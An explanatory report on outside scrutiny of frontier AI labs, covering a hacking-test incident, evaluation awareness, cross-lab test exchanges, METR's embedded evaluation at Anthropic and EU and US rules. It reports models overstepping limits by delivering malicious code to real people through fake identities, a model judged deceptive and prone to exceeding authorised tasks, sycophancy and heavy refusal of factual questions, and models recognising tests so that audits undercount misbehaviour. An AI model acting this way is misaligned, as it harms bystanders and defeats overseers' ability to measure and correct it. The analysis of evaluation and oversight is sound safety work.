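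They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
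| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver an attack. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring, though, because it held back mainly when it predicted that it would fail.

Rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8 are hard to reconcile with "roughly comparable", but they don't prove that Anthropic's tests were wrong. The institute wrote its scenarios after seeing the incident, so it was testing a known weakness, and an average over many kinds of behaviour can easily hide a large difference in one. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room for its work, and might have attacked more often in longer runs. Still, Anthropic's tests don't seem to have covered behaviour like that in the incident. According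 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic said it had never seen this kind of manipulation of real people in an earlier incident or an internal evaluation.

### How Anthropic read the same incident

Anthropic replayed the worst run many times, also without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. That fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. In replays that started after the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time, or 5% when the edits showed that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum".

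The 13% doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's finding that 16 edits made no difference, because the two methods differed. The institute restarted the run much later, when the malicious code was ready to submit, and changed the facts in the model's summary, whereas Anthropic had changed the model's own reasoning. Where the methods are most alike, both show that telling Mythos 5 its target was real had very little effect once it had committed to the attack.

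Both also found that newer Claude models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), while the institute can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. The institute also suspects that Mythos 5's training favoured finishing tasks, but it can't check because it lacks the necessary information about that training, which Anthropic has.

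The institute's testing had weaknesses too. The instructions for some challenges mistakenly ruled out the intended route to the data, which made an honest solution very difficult or impossible. Anthropic judged the model's overreach somewhat less severe for this reason. Leaving internet access on put real people at risk. The institute was also less independent of Anthropic than it might appear, since it ran its 100 scenarios on its own version of Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and used Claude Opus 5 to generate the questions. Reusing a tool saves time, but the tests can then reflect its makers' assumptions.

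### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs. Later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

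Suppose a model suspects a test in a share p of cases. It misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it doesn't. The auditor measures

m = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If p is 0.96 and the model always behaves well when suspicious, then a is zero and the auditor measures a misbehavior rate of only 4% of b. A model that misbehaves 25% of the time when it suspects nothing would misbehave in 1% of tests. In 500 tests, the model would suspect nothing in only about 20. If it behaved well in all 20, b could still be nearly 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

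These are pessimistic assumptions. A model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and it may behave the same way whether or not it believes it, though a good test result can't show this. ARI's *AI safety research highlights of 2025* describes an earlier case, in which a training method cut signs of covert scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini by a factor of about 30. Evaluation awareness may have caused part of the drop.

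The same formula helps to judge the newer Claude models. If Mythos 5.1, when it suspected nothing, were as willing to attack as Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test 99.5% of the time to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. If it suspected tests much less often than that, the model would have improved. Suspicion is hard to measure, though, because models may recognise a test without writing that they have. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, although the question may have given it the idea. Some real improvement seems likely, but nobody can yet tell how much.

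A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that the people it is dealing with are simulated, because it may then attack them when it would have left real people alone. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be with real people. This is only limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while insisting that he was simulated.

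Testers inside and outside the lab both rely on invented situations, so a model that recognises tests undermines the work of both groups. An outsider's unfamiliar scenarios may be harder to recognise than ones the lab has reused for years, but they won't help if the model has learned what tests look like in general. The best alternative is evidence from real use, most of which belongs to the lab.

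### What only the lab can do

Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how much can be learned from that evidence. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

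No outsider could have run that search without the company's records, but the company found the gap in its first search only because it was preparing to show the transcripts to an outsider.

A lab can also act immediately on what it finds. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the day it recognised the problem, and a lab that finds a fault before release can withhold the model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

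This is strong evidence that in-house tests can stop a commercially important release, which they failed to do with GPT-4o. It is much weaker evidence about the faults those tests miss. Outsiders also can't tell how far below the standard the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard with a competitor's launch a week away.

### Exchanging tests

A competitor can find faults in a lab's models that the lab's own staff didn't think of. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could test the models more directly.

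Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy. A few months earlier, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its test of factual accuracy. o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

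The 70% figure shows why the results are hard to compare. The models could not browse the web, so a model that normally looks things up had to guess or refuse. Whether refusing is a fault depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the companies had trained their models according to different views on that. Each lab also knew its own models far better than its competitor's, including which settings and instructions suited them. For this reason, OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

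An exchange is therefore better at finding faults than at ranking models. A fault is worth investigating however the tester found it, and the model's developer can repeat the test with settings it considers fair. But competitors hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers, so they will share some assumptions. They also choose when to take part and what to publish. An exchange held every year or two on models already in public use would not have caught the GPT-4o update before its release.

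### Testing against published rules

Anyone can test a model against its developer's published rules without asking permission. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated this for 16 models from six companies. GPT-4.1 wrote test questions for each rule. One scenario for the rule "be rationally optimistic" involved a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The researchers kept 20 questions per rule, put them to each model and had a judge model decide whether each answer followed the rule.

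They asked that a company's model follow the company's rules, as judged by another copy of that model or a sibling model. They consider this the bare minimum and call it three-way consistency.

| Company | Rules | Questions | Answers that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

A company can hardly attribute a low score here to an unfriendly judge, and the scores changed little when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies. But the table is a poor ranking because each company faced different rules. Google's came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, while the models tested were from its later Gemini family. The researchers also chose questions to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so a score of 75.9% doesn't mean the model breaks its rules in a quarter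 of ordinary conversations. Each rule had only 20 questions, so a score of 75% on a single rule has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. All 16 models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

The judges could also be too literal. One of OpenAI's rules told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, although CPR could save the person's life. The wording of the rule was at fault, as anyone who read the answers would see, but an outsider who saw only the low scores would conclude that the models ignored danger.

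Published rules would have helped outsiders test GPT-4o, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Anyone could have turned that rule into a few hundred questions and compared the old model with the new one on the day of the release. Outsiders can also write new questions for every test, which makes it harder for training to drift towards the questions. Outsiders will still miss any failure that the rules don't mention, and a company is unlikely to have written rules about failures it didn't foresee.

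Short questions also can't replace long tasks in testing. Mythos 5 could tell the institute's researchers that attacking the maintainer would harm a real person, and it would have passed a SpecEval question on the subject. To find out whether the model follows the rule, a tester has to give it a difficult task, tools and a reason to break the rule.

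## Outside evaluators working inside a lab

Outside evaluators may think of failures that a lab's staff miss because of shared blind spots, but they lack the staff's access to the lab's records. To address this, some AI companies are now taking in embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that outside evaluators work inside all AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says these evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and gives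 METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A few outsiders would therefore see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations.

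According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk assessors use. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

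### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By then, METR had already been at Anthropic for two months, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. The question matters because a lab whose models help build better models could start improving them faster than outsiders expect or can respond to.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. METR used them mostly for data analysis.

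The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it was useful to know when each model became available to most employees, because METR could then put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. An outsider who follows only product launches can't tell when a new model starts helping to build the next one.

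Interviews also let METR ask questions, which an overhearer can't do. An evaluator who doesn't understand an internal chart, for example, can ask the person who made it. But METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR still got more access than it had expected.

### How much faster?

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

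| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | Neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised METR |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR said that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark evidence alone is compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that readers can't see.

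Unreleased models made a visible difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.)

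METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

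### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators say that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They list the important kinds of evidence they could and could not discuss, though they found some removals hard even to describe without revealing the contents. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

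Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. Detailed evidence of what speeds up AI research could also show other labs how to do it, and an evaluation meant to reduce risk shouldn't help them go faster. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. METR can tell the difference because it saw what was left out, but readers can't. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

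The redactions were also broader than the October announcement suggests. According to Сизов, the announced terms give Anthropic no veto over publication and let it demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The acceleration study began two months before the announcement, which may be why the study's redaction terms covered any non-public information.

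An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed a different part of the company's safety case under harsher terms. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, and did neither. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a company will want to remove, so the right to publish becomes more important as access improves.

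### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access exposed one gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. Brinsa, who compares the two, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

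According to Brinsa, METR worked through the private report's figures and found that one leading indicator showed a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Both versions may be accurate, but they leave a reader with very different beliefs. If the true figure is normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that it exceeds 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but someone who read only the public sentence would have no reason to think the question was close.

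Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold based on doubling, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

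In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without the private report, an outsider would have had little basis for challenging Anthropic on this. The arrangement worked here, since METR found an important discrepancy and was able to publish it.

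### Trusting the evaluator instead

Suppose the sales manager's employer gives the accountant a desk beside her for eleven weeks. He learns who J is and what B stands for in her messages. He reports that her spending has roughly doubled, but says that most of the receipts behind this conclusion are confidential. The employer is better off, because the accountant has less reason than the manager to make the spending look good. But the employer still doesn't understand her messages, so it has to trust the accountant.

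Forecasters have already relied on METR's judgment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI systems will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers. From METR's estimate of a doubling and its guess that AI caused about 80% of it, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times (on a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 = 1.74). They all now expect such systems in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

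They quote METR's uncertainty and say their conclusion depends on METR being right. But neither they nor their readers can check the 80%, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence METR used to weigh competing explanations. Shorter accounts drop the uncertainty. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

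### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, had argued in September for a much more open approach. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to ask outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and training can inflate scores on alignment benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should form hypotheses about risk and look for evidence that could test them, as scientists do.

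The evaluators should then publish as much of that evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust them not to lie, but could judge difficult questions of interpretation for themselves. Cotra expects three benefits.

Companies would learn from one another. Rivals find it legally and socially awkward to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work, which rarely includes enough detail to copy them.

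Scientists outside the companies could also help set safety standards. Like everyone else, they would suffer from a catastrophe, but they have less to gain than company employees from moving quickly, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

Finally, the public could judge evaluators who had to publish their evidence and methods. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

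Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. METR's August investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

The November assessment falls well short of that. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment, and she had not seen the unredacted version when she wrote about it, so she was relying on her colleagues' judgment about the redacted evidence.

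Her argument is harder to apply to this assessment than to most safety research. She wants competitors to copy better ways to monitor AI agents, but Anthropic says it wants to prevent them from copying faster ways to build more capable models. Declining to answer is therefore more reasonable for questions about research methods than for questions about monitoring or incidents. But a redaction makes the evaluator harder to judge, whatever the reason for it.

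Two measures could partly make up for readers being unable to see the evidence. METR could publish predictions based on it, such as how Anthropic's next few models will score on the index, and outsiders could check those predictions when the models come out. A second evaluator with different ties could also read the same evidence and write a separate assessment. Both measures would give readers a better basis for deciding whether to trust METR.

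### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges thinks the arrangement can't work at all as a check on Anthropic, and published objections to it a month before the company announced the terms.

Gyges objects that METR's social ties would probably require it to withdraw under the standards that apply to financial auditors. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some lab staff. The disclosure, which predates Gyges's objection, tells readers that a conflict of interest may exist but doesn't remove it.

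METR's funding is another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges considers worth millions of dollars. METR says on its website that it uses these tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so they support more than tests of the donor's models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and says that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it. METR also has other funding, and in August it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

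METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The staff survey behind the claim was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It also agreed in November that the risk was low. A sceptic could say that METR criticises Anthropic's reasoning but never its conclusions, though two agreements aren't much of a pattern, and METR may have been right.

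The objection about staffing is stronger. METR had about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, while Anthropic has thousands. METR investigated one question in eleven weeks with two and a half people, but a team that size can't watch everything a company does. Even six people would have to choose what to look at and could easily miss a problem elsewhere. METR can hire with its new funding, but experienced evaluators are scarce.

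Gyges ranks revocable access as the least important objection, but it is the clearest difference between METR and a bank supervisor. A supervisor works for the government, and a bank can't remove her for writing an unwelcome report. Anthropic invited METR and could stop inviting it, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the company even if nobody threatens it. The right to publish helps, because Anthropic would attract suspicion if it ended the arrangement right after a critical report. But that protection depends on public attention, which may be lowest for technical findings.

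Gyges also accuses Amodei of trying to sabotage real oversight, but the facts in the essay don't establish that. The other objections would hold even if everyone involved were sincere. They show that METR can't do a regulator's job, though it might still produce useful evidence.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026, sets a more detailed standard. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it in a personal capacity, including one who works at METR. The METR arrangement meets the letter's five conditions to varying degrees.

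| What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no significant commercial ties to AI companies and no pay that depends on findings | Mostly met. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment, but it accepts tokens and has social ties to lab staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Partly met. Anthropic works with other evaluators, and METR reported that its team was not unanimous, but METR made this assessment alone |
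| Openness about methods, access and findings, with a time-limited redaction process that only protects critical interests | Largely unmet. METR described its access and the redactions, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Partly met. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for cash, but does depend on it for access |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees, including candid private talks with staff | Mostly met. METR had internal data and interviews, but Anthropic could decline requests |

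The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, so Anthropic's stated reason could satisfy that part of the condition. It also asks for a time limit on the redaction process, but sets no date for releasing what a company removes. Such a date would help here because details of how a lab speeds up its research lose commercial value as competitors catch up, and releasing them later would let outsiders check METR's judgment. The evidence would come too late to affect decisions about the models it describes, but it would show whether METR had read it well, which matters for METR's next assessment.

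The letter also calls for conditions like these to be written into standards and enforced. One example it cites is AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations that some evaluators have begun to adopt. It says embedded evaluators should complement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

Anthropic comes closest to the letter on access, but access is only a start. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that the results are useful once companies have let evaluators in. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

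METR cites informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in which staff said that the company's most capable model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Only someone with inside access could have collected that number, but it is poor evidence of how fast the company's models are improving. People may misjudge their own speed, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that overall progress was about two times faster. An evaluator with the same access but less expertise might have reported the staff's figure instead.

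### When employees talk to an evaluator

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain what the records mean. If those employees aren't sure what the company's rules allow them to say, their safest course is to tell the evaluator less.

An evaluator can answer some questions by testing a system directly. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. For other questions, such as how much AI speeds up research, an evaluator depends much more on what staff are willing to explain.

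In its letter, the forum asks companies to allow candid private conversations and to protect evaluators from retaliation, but none of its five conditions protects the employees who talk to them. A company could protect those employees by letting them tell embedded evaluators anything relevant to the assessment, then redacting secrets before publication. It would then have to trust the evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company may reasonably want to keep some material on its own machines, but it should tell employees which material before the first interview.

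## Laws and standards that require outside scrutiny

METR could study Anthropic because Anthropic let it in. When outside evaluation is by invitation, a company that expects bad findings can invite nobody, wait until it has fixed the worst problems, or pick a lenient evaluator. A law can take these choices away. It also makes a missing audit a violation that a regulator can act on, whereas a company without a voluntary audit may be hiding something or may just not have got round to it.

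Most existing rules remove only some of the company's choices. The table compares the main ones as of December 2026.

| Measure | What an outsider may see | Who chooses and pays the outsider | What becomes public | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The model, including its reasoning and internal activity | The developer chooses, and can pay | A summary of the risk report, where this helps to manage the risk | It has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act |
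| EU Commission's own powers | Documents and the model | The Commission uses its staff or appoints experts | Nothing automatically | Fines and loss of access to the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer publishes | The developer, if it hires anyone | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No penalty for refusing an auditor |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only what the developer publishes | The developer, if it hires anyone | A safety framework | No penalty for refusing an auditor |
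| White House Accord | Whatever the company shows its auditor | The company | Findings go to a committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act | Data from very large platforms and search engines | A regulator vets researchers, who bring their own funding | The researchers' results | Fines |

### Europe's rule and its two exceptions

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how, and its signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, so not every such developer has to allow outside evaluation. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers may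 show they comply with the Act by other means, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of what outside evaluators can see when they have adequate access, including the model's chains of thought, its internal activity, and a version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model might do if the safeguards failed. The list is not a minimum requirement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, complain that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. They add that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time.

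A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that judgment depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Benchmarks can miss the faults an outside evaluator would look for. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o scored well on standard tests but flattered its users, and a model with a hidden loyalty could match its predecessor on every benchmark.

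The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. It would be unfair to punish a developer for a shortage it didn't cause. But under this exception, a developer that would prefer not to be examined benefits from the shortage and has no reason to help train more evaluators.

Signatories pick their own evaluators. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, wants to limit that choice by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports on a workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan. It says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A strict reading would exclude a firm that depends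 on one developer's fees, but the Office has described its views as subject to change.

The Commission's own powers don't depend on the Code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the developer doesn't choose when the evaluation happens or who does it.

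The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission may struggle to do much more than ask questions, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size can't look closely at every model. But as with tax inspections, occasional checks can still keep developers honest if developers can't predict which model the Commission will pick.

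### American laws that rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also disclose in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any.

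The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework. Promising outside evaluation in a framework therefore makes a voluntary practice close to a legal duty, which unfortunately also gives developers a reason to promise less. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or their superiors, but it doesn't specifically protect those who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

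Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Like SB 53, the Act gives outsiders more information but does not require developers to hire an auditor.

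Congress could still override both laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal to pre-empt state AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected it in July.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for an outside auditor. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team and then an independent outsider check that the monitoring works, and send all the reports to an independent committee of its board.

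Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that turned its auditor away would break a promise but not the law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a formal version of industry self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, described it as only "a start". The accord might acquire some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely told investors an auditor had approved its controls could be sued for misleading them.

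The federal government may also do some of the examining itself. After an executive order in June, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for up to 30 days of government access. These reviews are voluntary as well. In August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the rules for the reviews. If it doesn't, outsiders who hear that a model has passed won't know what the review required.

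### Designs for a stronger American rule

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, compares their designs. Some proposals would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would create a market of private organisations that certify models, a single body that tests them, or a government agency that approves them before release. Some would place evaluators inside AI companies.

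The designs differ most in how much choice they leave the company. In a market of certifiers, a company can choose the most lenient one unless somebody supervises them all. A single testing body prevents this, but any failure it doesn't think to test for goes unnoticed in every company's models. An agency that approves releases can respond most strongly when a company refuses access, because it can keep a model it can't examine off the market. But it would need enough staff to avoid delaying harmless models, and approval before release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

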